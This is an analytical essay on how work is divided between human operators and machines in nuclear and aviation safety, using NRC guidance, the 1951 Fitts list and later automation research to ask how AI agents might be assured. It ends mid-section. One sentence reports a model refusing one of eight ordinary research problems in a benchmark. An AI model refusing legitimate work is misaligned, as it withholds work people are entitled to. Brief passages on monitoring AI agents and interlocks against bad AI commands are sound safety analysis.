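# Human operators as general-purpose components: how work is divided between people and machines, how safety regimes assure the people, and what this offers for AI agents

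## The human operator as a general-purpose component

A human operator is a person who monitors and controls a technical system while it runs, such as a reactor operator or an airline pilot. Engineers who build such systems have to decide which work to give to people and which to machines, a decision called function allocation. They also need grounds for believing that the people will do their part properly. Both problems belong to human factors engineering, which fits equipment and work to what people can and cannot do. The literature on function allocation goes back at least to the Fitts list of 1951, a short comparison of what people and machines each did better.

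For most of that time the machine was a device with a narrow purpose. An AI agent, by contrast, is a general-purpose AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. It can do far more than any single job requires, and in that respect it resembles the operator more than the equipment. Industries that depend on operators have developed elaborate methods for gaining confidence in them, and anyone who wants to put an agent in charge of something dangerous might hope to use the same methods. Whether they would work for agents depends on why they work for people.

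### A pump, and the person who starts it

The terms are easier to define with an example, in which the plant and all its figures are invented. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its normal cooling. An alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator has 30 minutes to start backup cooling before the fuel begins to overheat.

The plant is a system, a collection of parts that work together for a purpose. Each part, including the operator, is an element. A function is something the system must accomplish, described without specifying who or what does it. For example, "remove heat from the fuel when normal cooling fails" is a function, whether a person, a relay or gravity moves the water. A requirement is more exact and specifies what must happen, how well, and under which conditions. Allocation means deciding whether people, machines or both carry out each function. The results contribute to a safety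 case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

It is fairly easy to gather evidence that the backup pump meets its specification, which might call for 50 litres of water a second, against a given pressure, for 72 hours, in a room at 50 degrees Celsius. The maker can run the pump on a test stand, inspectors can measure the shaft and examine the welds, and engineers can calculate how fast the bearings will wear. Together, they can check every line of the specification. Showing by test, analysis or inspection that one part of a system meets its own written specification is called element verification. US regulation builds on this practice. The first criterion in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50 requires a plant's builders to design, make and test equipment important to safety to quality standards that match the importance of its function.

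The method works because a pump's behaviour is limited and predictable. It can fail in only a few ways, such as failing to start, stopping early, delivering too little or leaking. A second pump built from the same drawings will behave almost exactly like the first. Engineers can also use physics to infer how a pump will perform between test points, so one that works at 40 degrees and at 60 will also work at 50.

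The same document is harder to write for the operator. It can start with a simple requirement, such as starting backup cooling within 30 minutes of the alarm, but a plant employs operators largely for situations that nobody wrote down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives an example in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. In a pressurised water reactor, thin tubes separate the radioactive water that has passed through the core from the clean water that becomes steam. When a tube bursts, radiation on the clean side normally reveals it. If the radiation monitors there have also failed, the crew has only slight changes in pressure and level to go on, and other faults can produce those too. Operators may then have to work out the cause from their understanding of the plant. A specification could require them to "diagnose correctly any combination of failures", but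 no finite set of tests would show that they can.

The range of harmful things an operator can do is just as open-ended. Unlike a pump, an operator can dismiss an alarm as false or start the wrong equipment because it looks like the right one. The NRC therefore has test teams record errors of commission, where someone does something the task did not call for, as well as errors of omission. Operators also adapt their tools. They leave notes on panels as memory aids and use systems in ways the designers did not anticipate, so the NRC tells anyone replacing an old control system to find out how people actually used it.

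Operators with the same training also perform differently from one another, and the same operator performs differently at the start of a day shift and at the end of a night shift. An inspector can measure the clearance in a bearing but cannot directly examine what produces an operator's actions. The inspector can only observe those actions, ask questions, and listen to the operator's own explanation, which may be mistaken even when it is honest.

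A general-purpose component can behave in far more ways than its assigned functions require. This breadth is the reason for having a human operator, so it should not be treated as a defect to be designed out. It allows a crew to find a burst tube without a radiation monitor, but also to misread an alarm. Regulators therefore rely on selection, training, procedures, licences and trials of whole crews, rather than trying to verify an operator as they would a pump. Each of these five measures is an assurance route, a way of gaining justified confidence in a component.

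### How a requirement on a machine becomes a requirement on a workplace

NUREG-0711, Revision 3 (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) is the current version of the review model that NRC staff use to judge how well an applicant for a reactor licence has provided for the people who will run and maintain the plant. It draws on studies of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other accidents in which errors arising from poor control rooms, procedures and training played a significant part.

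The document is guidance and is not binding by itself, but applicants under the newer Part 53 licensing rules are legally required to carry out two of its analyses (eCFR). O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer reviewers to Revision 3 for the detailed procedures. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the NRC wants to revise its reactor regulations broadly, and that the changes would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible.

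The review works from the top down. Once the applicant has a qualified team and has studied what went wrong in earlier plants, designers start with functional requirements analysis, in which they break a goal down until they reach a piece of equipment or a human action. The NRC's example goes from the goal of safety to the function of removing heat from the reactor, then to a process called feed and bleed (pumping cool water in while letting hot coolant out), then to the pressure relief system, and finally to a single relief valve. For each high-level function, the designers record which conditions show that the plant needs it, which readings show that it is available, running and having its effect, and when it can stop.

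None of this determines who acts. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan*, for the company's US-APWR reactor, follows the same steps, from plant goals to critical functions and then to "success paths", the plant configurations that can perform each function. The designers choose between human, machine and shared control only after these steps.

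That choice is called function allocation, and the NRC describes five levels of it. In manual control, people perform the function. In shared operation, automation performs part of it. In operation by consent, automation takes over when a person directs it to, under close supervision. In operation by exception, it runs on its own unless predefined circumstances require a person. The fifth level is fully automatic. Automation suits actions that must be very fast, frequently repeated or very precise. For example, an action needed within seconds of a pump's failure should probably be automated, because operators are unlikely to recognise the failure in time. People suit functions that need knowledge and judgement. The NRC adds that, ability aside, it can be worth leaving work with operators so that they stay alert and aware of what the plant is doing, since they may have to take over. Cost,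 technical feasibility and existing practice also affect the choice.

In the invented plant, 30 minutes is enough time for a person to respond. The alarm can come from a leak in either of two cooling loops, and starting the pump on the leaking loop would only send water onto the floor. The designers give the operator the job of working out which loop is intact.

The next step is task analysis. If the designers had chosen a machine, they would have divided "cooling flow within 30 minutes of the alarm" into specifications for a sensor, a logic unit and a motor starter, each of which a maker can meet and a tester can check. Nobody can build a 30-minute limit into a person, so designers instead set requirements for the things around the operator. The NRC lists the topics that a task description should cover, and for the cooling task they are roughly as follows.

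| Topic | What the 30-minute requirement turns into |
|---|---|
| Alerts | An alarm that operators can hear and can tell apart from the others |
| Information | Pressure and flow readings for both loops, in a useful range and precision, and a reading that confirms the pump is delivering |
| Decision-making | A way of telling the leaking loop from the sound one |
| Response | A time estimate for each step: acknowledge the alarm, find the procedure, open a valve by hand, start the pump |
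| Teamwork and communication | A link between the control room and the colleague at the valve |
| Workload | No competing duty in the same half hour |
| Task support | Protective gloves that still allow a grip on the valve, and time to put them on |
| Workplace factors | A lit, passable route to the valve and space to turn it |

An engineer can specify, and an inspector can check, almost everything in the right-hand column. The table does not cover what the operator will do with it all.

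In the later steps, staffing analysts use these results to group tasks into jobs. They check whether the smallest permitted shift has enough qualified people, and whether the colleague who should open the valve might be away with the fire brigade. Other analysts identify the human actions that matter most to safety. They find some through probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how accidents could develop and how likely each one is. They find others, called credited human actions, in accident analyses that rely on an operator to act. Starting the backup cooling is a credited action, so the NRC treats it as important whatever the risk calculation shows, and it gets special attention from then on.

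Interface designers must make errors in an important action unlikely and easy to detect. They follow a style guide with rules concrete enough to check, including the colour of the most urgent alarms, and they must allow for tired operators and failed lighting. Procedure writers draw on the same task analysis. Their emergency procedures start from symptoms, so that a crew can begin before it knows the cause. Wherever possible, someone walks through the steps in a simulator or in the plant. Instructors also derive their learning objectives from the tasks, and they revise the course according to how its graduates perform at work.

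Verification and validation complete the design. Verification, as the NRC uses the word, covers the interface but not the operator. Checkers compare the interface with the task analysis to see that it has every alarm, display and control the tasks need and no useless ones. They then compare it with the design guidelines, where a single departure in one place is enough for a mark of "discrepant". Operators are included in integrated system validation, in which crews run a simulated plant and testers see whether crew, equipment and procedures together keep it safe.

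Much of the NRC's advice on these trials deals with the difficulty of testing people. The crews must resemble those who will run the plant in licence, experience, age and other respects, and the testers may not pick crews known to perform well. Scenarios should include problems that no procedure fully covers, bursts of signals after a long quiet spell, and situations set up to provoke mistakes. They should not rely on textbook accidents. Crews train until their results stop improving, but never on the test scenarios. Unlike pumps, participants may still try to give the testers the data they seem to want, or do unusually well because they know they are being watched. Testers allow a margin because real performance may vary somewhat more than performance in the trials. If a crew misses a pass mark, the testers log a discrepancy, which the applicant must resolve before the design can be accepted.

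These simulator tests are good evidence about a design but weaker evidence about any particular operator. The NRC acknowledges that simulated accidents may lack the conflict between production and safety that can arise in real ones. The tests also use too few crews for random assignment of scenarios, the usual way to control bias, to work, so testers balance the scenarios by hand. The crew on shift during a real accident may well include nobody who was tested. After start-up, the plant continues to monitor its staff's performance, and control-room operators need their own licences, which are based on individual examinations.

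### The same job for an AI agent

Suppose someone proposes putting an AI agent in charge of the backup cooling. The agent would receive the same alarms and readings as the operator, work out which loop is sound, and start the pump. Where does the agent belong in the sequence?

Function allocation under NUREG-0711 assigns work to personnel or to automation, meaning hardware and software. An AI agent is software, so it would be specified and tested against that specification, like the motor starter. But most of the obstacles to doing this with an operator also apply to an agent. Developers train a model, and no document lists everything it will do. Its behaviour is open-ended, which is presumably why anyone would prefer it to a relay for the question of the leaking loop. Engineers can read every number inside it, but researchers can so far interpret only part of what those numbers do. The comparison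 is poor only on variation, because copies of a model are identical in a way that operators never are. Even so, one copy may respond differently to two wordings of the same alarm message.

NRC staff have begun to ask how such systems affect function allocation. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, group AI, machine learning and adaptive systems as "non-human agents". They note that the main technical basis for the allocation guidance in NUREG-0711 dates from 1983, and they find it increasingly unclear whether the methods described there still fit modern control rooms. They suggest that fixed choices between human and machine may have to give way to allocations that change with the context. These concerns are about how to divide the work, and they leave open how anyone would gain confidence in an agent once it has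 its share.

Selection, training, plant procedures and the operators' examination each help assure human operators because of some fact about people, which usually goes unstated because everyone in the industry takes it for granted. These methods are an obvious starting point for assuring AI agents, but for each one we need to ask which fact makes it good evidence about people and whether that fact is also true of the agent.

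Integrated system validation can test the question. A few crews can represent all the others because they come from the same licensed population and have had the same training. An agent has an advantage over people here because the copy that passes the trials can be the copy that goes into the plant. Testers could also put it through thousands of simulated coolant leaks, where a human crew would manage a few dozen. This advantage lasts only until the developer updates the model, because the trials tested the earlier version.

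A few scenarios can represent many, on the other hand, because operators apply what they understand from one case to the next. A crew that handles a leak in the first loop will very probably handle one in the second. Long experience with people supports that inference, but for an agent it needs separate evidence, and a large number of runs provides that evidence only for leaks like those in the simulator. The allowance for the effect of being watched raises a similar difficulty. The NRC asks for standard instructions and a margin of error with human participants in mind, and trials with human crews cannot establish how large a margin an agent would need.

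## The Fitts list of 1951 and where its items stand now

The best-known guide to dividing work between people and machines fills part of one page in a report on air traffic control. In 1950 aircraft sometimes waited several hours to land at busy American airports, and the federal Air Navigation Development Board was planning new equipment to move them faster. The Board also paid for a plan of research on the people who would use the equipment, and the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology took on the work. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, led a group of ten psychologists who visited control centres, questioned controllers and studied the Board's plans. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), proposed research on topics ranging from cockpit displays to radio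 messages.

Their third chapter deals with a more basic problem. A decision to build a machine for some task usually assumes that the machine will do it better, faster or more reliably than a person, and the group found few rules for deciding whether it would. To show the range of possibilities, they described four roles that people might have in a future system:

- Fully automatic control, with no operators at all. Human engineering would then deal only with how people build and maintain the machines.
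- Automatic control with human monitoring. People would maintain the equipment, watch it and take over when it failed.
- Semi-automatic control, in which machines do most of the work and people perform certain critical functions that call for reasoning, planning and decisions.
- Human control with better equipment. People would go on doing most of the critical tasks, as controllers did in 1951, with improved displays, computers and communication links.

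The NRC's five levels cover much the same range. Fitts and colleagues did not think all four roles were equally feasible or desirable. To help planners choose among them, they compared what people and machines could do.

### Eleven items, and the rule that readers made of them

| Who did better in 1951 | Ability | The authors' illustration or reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | The flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night |
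| People | Recognising patterns of light or sound | Your own car, in any light and from any angle |
| People | Improvising and changing procedure | The many ways of writing the same paragraph |
| People | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Experiences that a person can still call up years later |
| People | Reasoning inductively, from many observations to a new principle | The original idea behind Einstein's theory |
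| People | Exercising judgement | A controller in an emergency unlike any earlier one |
| Machines | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Disoriented pilots took about 1.5 seconds to begin levelling an aircraft by instruments |
| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine work | Fewer errors, more uniform responses and no boredom |
| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | Controllers often had to ask pilots to confirm that they had understood critical information |
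| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | A computer can examine every deduction from a set of postulates, once someone has built the postulates in |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person can work effectively on only one hard problem at a time |

The number of items varies within the report. The summary at the front has six on each side, with speed and power as separate entries and no mention of judgement.

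Readers concluded from the list that each function should go to a person or a machine, whichever performs it better. Engineers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In the invented nuclear plant, an alarm circuit would monitor coolant pressure constantly, because the work is routine, and the operator would work out which loop is leaking, because that takes judgement.

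The chapter does not state the rule in that form. Fitts and colleagues called their comparisons a starting point and listed several things that comparing abilities leaves out. One was cost, since for any fixed budget there was probably a single best combination of people and machines. Another was a machine's effect on people's skills. A pilot who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the ability to land by hand. They also worried about careers, because controllers had told them that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job.

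Scholars have attacked and defended the rule ever since. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and that the effort was "trivial and somewhat misleading". In the same work he argued that if engineers cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows that nobody yet understands how the person does it. On that view, the human half of the list consisted of what psychologists could not explain in 1951, and it would shrink as they learned more. It has shrunk, but largely because developers now train models to do many of these things without first working out how people do them.

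### What the authors said around the list

Fitts and his co-authors compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not "foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". People who quote the list usually leave out this warning and three other points that bear more directly on safety.

One is a warning that automatic control with a human monitor often might not work well, because people who sit for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. The group cited experiments from 1949 and 1950 by Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist. Even a controller who stays awake cannot take over sensibly without knowing what the traffic was doing just before the emergency. The group called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for someone who has to stay alert, and concluded that operators need active and interesting tasks. A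 person assigned to watch an AI agent run a plant would have the same monitoring role.

The group proposed instead that machines monitor people. Equipment should prevent anyone, in the air or on the ground, from breaking a basic safety rule such as the one against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way: people moved the traffic along, and mainly automatic devices guarded against collisions. The same kind of check could stop a bad command from an AI agent, since it works the same way whoever issues the command. But it needs a rule that a simple device can apply. A device that refused to start the pump on the leaking loop would have to detect which loop was leaking, which is the hard part of the operator's job.

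The authors knew that the evidence for the claim about monitoring was inconclusive. They pointed out that people did monitor electrical substations, and they listed the claim among the hypotheses that the Board should pay someone to test. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee, wrote in the foreword that he expected readers to question the claim.

The third neglected point is that the item on judgement has a condition. According to the report, a controller who meets an emergency that is not exactly like any other can draw on similar cases "if he has been properly selected and trained". The item therefore assumes that somebody has already selected and trained the controller, and the report leaves the methods for doing so to other research. The condition also affects how to read modern contests between people and AI, because the result can depend heavily on which people took part.

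### The six human items in 2026

The claim about detection was narrow even in 1951. It covered only the faintest light or sound that a sense organ can pick up, and the authors added that instruments could respond to energy that eyes and ears cannot. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports that respondents rated machines ahead of people in detection, perception and long-term memory, although this is evidence of what people believe, not a test of either side. The item matters less than it seems in a control room, because operators cannot sense radiation and rely on monitors that an AI agent would also use. People probably keep an advantage where nobody thought to install a sensor, for example when someone walking past a pump notices an odd smell.

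Perception, in the report's sense, means recognising a thing even though the light or sound from it is different every time. By about 2010 computers could beat people at recognising faces and reading lips under some conditions. But the 1951 claim was about coping when conditions change, so these results are only partial evidence against it. The main comparisons of 2026 do not help much here, because they start after the perceiving is done. In a simulated medical case, for instance, somebody has already noticed the bleeding gums and written them down.

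There is little evidence on improvisation. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scores earlier predictions about AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. The forecaster had asked whether a model could play such a game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training and with little help from the surrounding software. Finishing is an achievement by that standard, but taking so many steps suggests persistence more than quick changes of plan. The game's rules also stay the same throughout, unlike conditions in an accident.

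Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a medical study, published in *Science* in October 2026, that shows more closely how models change course or fail to. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single AI model play a panel of five doctors. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, describes their jobs. One doctor ranks the three likeliest diagnoses, another picks up to three tests a round, a third argues against whatever diagnosis the others favour, a fourth watches the cost, and the last checks the work. The researchers included the third doctor to counter a problem they saw when they reviewed some of the cases, where GPT-5 and o3, working alone, had sometimes held on to a first impression for too long. Fitts and colleagues had written that a machine will try only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for. That is too strong for a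 current model, but the designers of this system did have to plan for it to question its first diagnosis.

One of the study's cases is a good test of recall, which on the 1951 list means both storing facts and finding the relevant one at the right moment. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that loosened and fell out. GPT-5 working alone ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and confirmed scurvy. Scurvy presumably appears many times in GPT-5's training data, so GPT-5 probably failed at retrieval.

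*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the doctors' accuracy on the hardest cases as 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. Looking things up seems to have made up for some of what they could not remember, but they still missed nearly two thirds of the diagnoses. A large model's obvious advantage in storage therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the doctors and the machine.

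The closest thing to a direct measurement of induction is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models choose experiments. It uses eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as how to select training data. The model or person being tested proposed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

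The score is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a given score ÷ hours the model needed to reach the same score

If a model takes 10 hours to reach a score that an expert reaches in 20, its multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 over six runs at each problem it attempted, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the remaining seven, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts.

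This is strong evidence that a machine can now learn from experiments at least as efficiently as good researchers can, on problems of this kind. The models were also compared with the best of two or three experts, which is a harder standard than a typical expert. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and the models did not have to decide what was worth studying. The test also rewards a good final product, whether or not anyone learned a general principle in making it, whereas Fitts and his colleagues had Einstein in mind. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores relative to the experts' have grown at a steady and much slower rate, doubling in a little over 14 months.

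Judgement was the vaguest item on the list. The authors called it a "nebulous ability" to use experience of similar cases to deal with a new one. Forecasting calls for a similar ability, and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

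People still did better individually. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The tie also depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 lost by about 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claims. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it fairly points out that all the Metaculus questions are short-term. It also reports that AI has not matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

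The machine's lead was much larger in the Microsoft study. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with the 36% for doctors with references. On more ordinary emergency cases, it scored 80% to the doctors' 47%, as 박 reports. The doctors were general practitioners and general internists. In a hospital, specialists or a team would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the study did not include them. By the 1951 condition, many of the doctors therefore had the wrong selection and training for the harder set. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the machine still led by 33 percentage points on those.

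Both sets were simulations, so they did not establish what would have happened to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft is planning a hospital study. The existing scores would nearly be enough for the allocation rule, which depends only on who does better. Someone writing a safety case would have to look at the roughly 50 journal cases that the system got wrong and ask whether anybody could have recognised the mistake in time to act.

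## Objections to dividing work by comparing abilities

A hospital that applied the allocation rule to Microsoft's results would assign diagnosis to the machine. Since the early 1960s, human factors researchers have argued that comparing abilities is not enough to decide whether a person or a machine should do a job, even when every score is correct. Defenders of the comparison reply that someone still has to divide the work, and that the critics offer no better way to do so.

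### Can a comparison favour the person?

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that comparing people with machines always leads to replacing the person. The comparison needs a common scale, and the scales engineers have (speed, precision and error rate) suit machines. To score a person's work on these scales, engineers must first describe it in machine terms. But once they have described a task exactly in those terms, they can build a machine to do it, and they can keep improving the machine while the person stays much the same. Jordan wanted people and machines to complement each other instead. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, whereas machines are consistent but have no flexibility.

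Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou, who defended the Fitts list about sixty years after it appeared, answered that Jordan had overlooked some of its contents. The list's human half includes abilities that nobody could describe in machine terms, such as inductive reasoning, so the comparison still left work for people. That answer became much weaker once developers could train machines without such a description.

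Jordan's remedy also fits AI agents poorly. Like a person, an AI agent is flexible but can be inconsistent, so a designer who pairs an agent with an operator cannot assume that each will make up for what the other lacks.

Harold Price raised two more practical difficulties in 1985. Comparing abilities clearly shows who should perform a function only when either the person or the machine does it well and the other does it badly. Some functions suit neither and many suit both, and the Fitts list doesn't help in those cases.

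Reactor designers can rely on physics for some of the functions that suit neither people nor machines, as Dickerson and colleagues point out. In large water-cooled reactors, the nuclear reaction slows down as the core gets hotter, which gives operators time to find the cause. Some safety systems move cooling water by gravity or natural circulation, without a pump or a command. People can still defeat such a system, for instance by leaving a bypass valve closed after maintenance, but it doesn't depend on anyone acting correctly during the accident. Functions that suit both people and machines are harder to assign, and AI agents will increase their number.

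Price's other difficulty was a lack of data. Methods for allocating functions assumed that designers could look up a figure for how well people perform a task and adjust it for the conditions of a new plant. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," he wrote. More than thirty years later, Jamieson and Skraaning quoted this in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and thought he was still right.

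The shortage has since eased a little. Dickerson and colleagues describe Rancor, a simplified control-room simulator, and a companion computer model that quickly generates large amounts of simulated human performance. People who are not operators can supply the data because the simulator includes only tasks that need practised skill or rule-following, but a plant least needs a person for those tasks. An AI agent is much easier to test in bulk, so a designer comparing it with an operator would often have good data on the agent and poor data on the operator.

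### What automation leaves for the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, published the most influential objection in 1983 under the title "Ironies of Automation". She used "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate her argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. As a system becomes more advanced, it depends more on its operator, who becomes less prepared to run it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often with little support. The operator must also watch the automation, even though the company installed it because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator. Watching it properly and taking over when it fails require the skill of someone who does the job regularly, which the operator no longer does.

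Suppose the designers of the invented plant automate the choice of cooling loop for every leak in which the pressure readings agree. The operator then handles only leaks in which the readings conflict. Such a leak may happen once in a career, and the operator will have to handle it without ever having worked through an easy one.

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation should help while it works and hurt when it breaks down. Testing this requires a way to rank systems by how automated they are. A ten-level scale from 1978 ranks them by how much authority the machine has. Level 5 corresponds to the NRC's operation by consent, and at level 6 the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Later researchers also distinguished four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the two ideas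 by counting a higher level or a later stage as a higher degree of automation. They then pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees.

For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures the correlation between the two rankings. Tau ranges from −1, when the outcome fell with every step up in automation, to 1, when it rose with every step.

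| Outcome | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when people took over after a breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. In the six experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them, the correlations were much stronger, at +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure comes from six experiments at most, so more data could easily change it. If it is right, performance after a breakdown suffers most when the machine starts to decide what to do, and an AI agent in charge of backup cooling would be well past that point.

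Researchers dispute whether any of this applies to trained operators. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied operators in realistic nuclear simulators for twenty years, looked at the other four separately and found no pattern in the correlations between automation and normal performance, which were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1. In their own experiment, licensed operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation made no difference to performance or workload, but it improved situation awareness, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

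In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning describe their work as a "road to disillusionment" and list control-room studies going back to 1997. They argue against the degree-of-automation trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment could not support such a strong conclusion.

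They have a point, because the results that Jamieson and Skraaning compare with the four earlier experiments include no measure of how well their operators coped after a breakdown, the half of the trade-off that matters most for safety. Only one of the five experiments, which used air traffic controllers, measured this. It found no effect, but one experiment is very little evidence for either side.

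Practitioners have complained about the levels themselves. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that gave their pilots a strict ladder of automation levels. The airlines dropped it after some experience, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, and the combinations have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reports that a task force advising the US Department of Defense had recommended abandoning the debate over how to define such levels, partly because a single mission contains many functions at once, and each can be divided differently between person and computer.

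Bainbridge's argument holds whenever an operator must take over a job they no longer do, so it does not depend on the ladder. Some organisations address this problem directly. Dickerson and colleagues mention airport baggage screeners, who see training images mixed in with real luggage so that they keep looking for things they almost never encounter. A more radical solution is to design a plant that is safe without operator action, so that the operator has no emergency task to forget.

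### When a new worker changes the work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked an assumption behind every list of this kind, that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. Automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The strengths and weaknesses on the list therefore describe the old way of working and are out of date by the time the machine is running. They thought designers should worry less about how to divide work between people and machines and instead ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

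Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from heart surgery, a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams adapting to a new computer system for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. Before each operation, somebody now had to plug in the cables, label each channel, zero the sensors and arrange the display into what staff came to call the "normal" screen, so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Comparing how well clinicians and computers read blood pressure would not have revealed this work, because it did not exist until the computer arrived.

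The researcher Gavan Lintern replied that people who give up on function allocation can't expect engineers to listen. This is hard to deny, because an electrician has to wire the backup pump to either a relay or a switch on the operator's desk, and can't choose between them from the phrase "get along together". But the objection still applies to anyone who makes the choice once, from a table of abilities, and never returns to it. A designer can allocate functions provisionally, watch a crew work with the result, and change the allocation when new jobs turn up.

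Hollnagel and Dekker raise a different objection, that these comparisons count human variability as a fault. Every design or procedure relies on a guess about future conditions, and the guess is always partly wrong. People compensate by acting in ways the designer didn't expect. On this view, the variability that makes people look unreliable beside a machine also keeps the machine useful, and an engineer who removes it will make the system worse.

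Hollnagel and Dekker are right that a plant needs this kind of adaptation, but more variation is not always better. An operator might skip a step because the valve is already open or because they are tired, and both count as variation. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variation "within acceptable limits", so somebody must still define the limits and show that the operator stays within them. Their argument also favours people over AI agents less clearly than it favoured them over relays. For instance, they object that automation forces its users to respond in one of the few ways it can recognise, but this is much less true of a model that accepts ordinary language. An agent can also change its approach when conditions change, though it needs to do so for good reasons, such as a conflicting pressure reading, and not for bad ones, such as the phrasing of a message.

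De Winter and Dodou tried to defend the list against all these objections by treating it as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers have already given to machines, rather than as a method for allocating new ones. They judged it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for models, including simplicity, plausibility and fit with the facts, and it did well. Machines have mostly taken over routine work, and people have kept diagnosis and planning. De Winter and Dodou also complained that theories about human-machine teamwork are hard to prove wrong because they never specify whether a particular function should be automated.

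This defence gives up a great deal. A theory of what engineers usually do gives the designer of a new plant no reason to do the same. As a theory it also has a rival explanation to face, because people who hand out work care about more than performance. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to play a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI worker. The participants knew how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with other work. The researchers fitted a model in which both facts affect the choice, and took the ratio of the two weights:

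exchange rate = weight on one point of accuracy ÷ weight on one point of enjoyment

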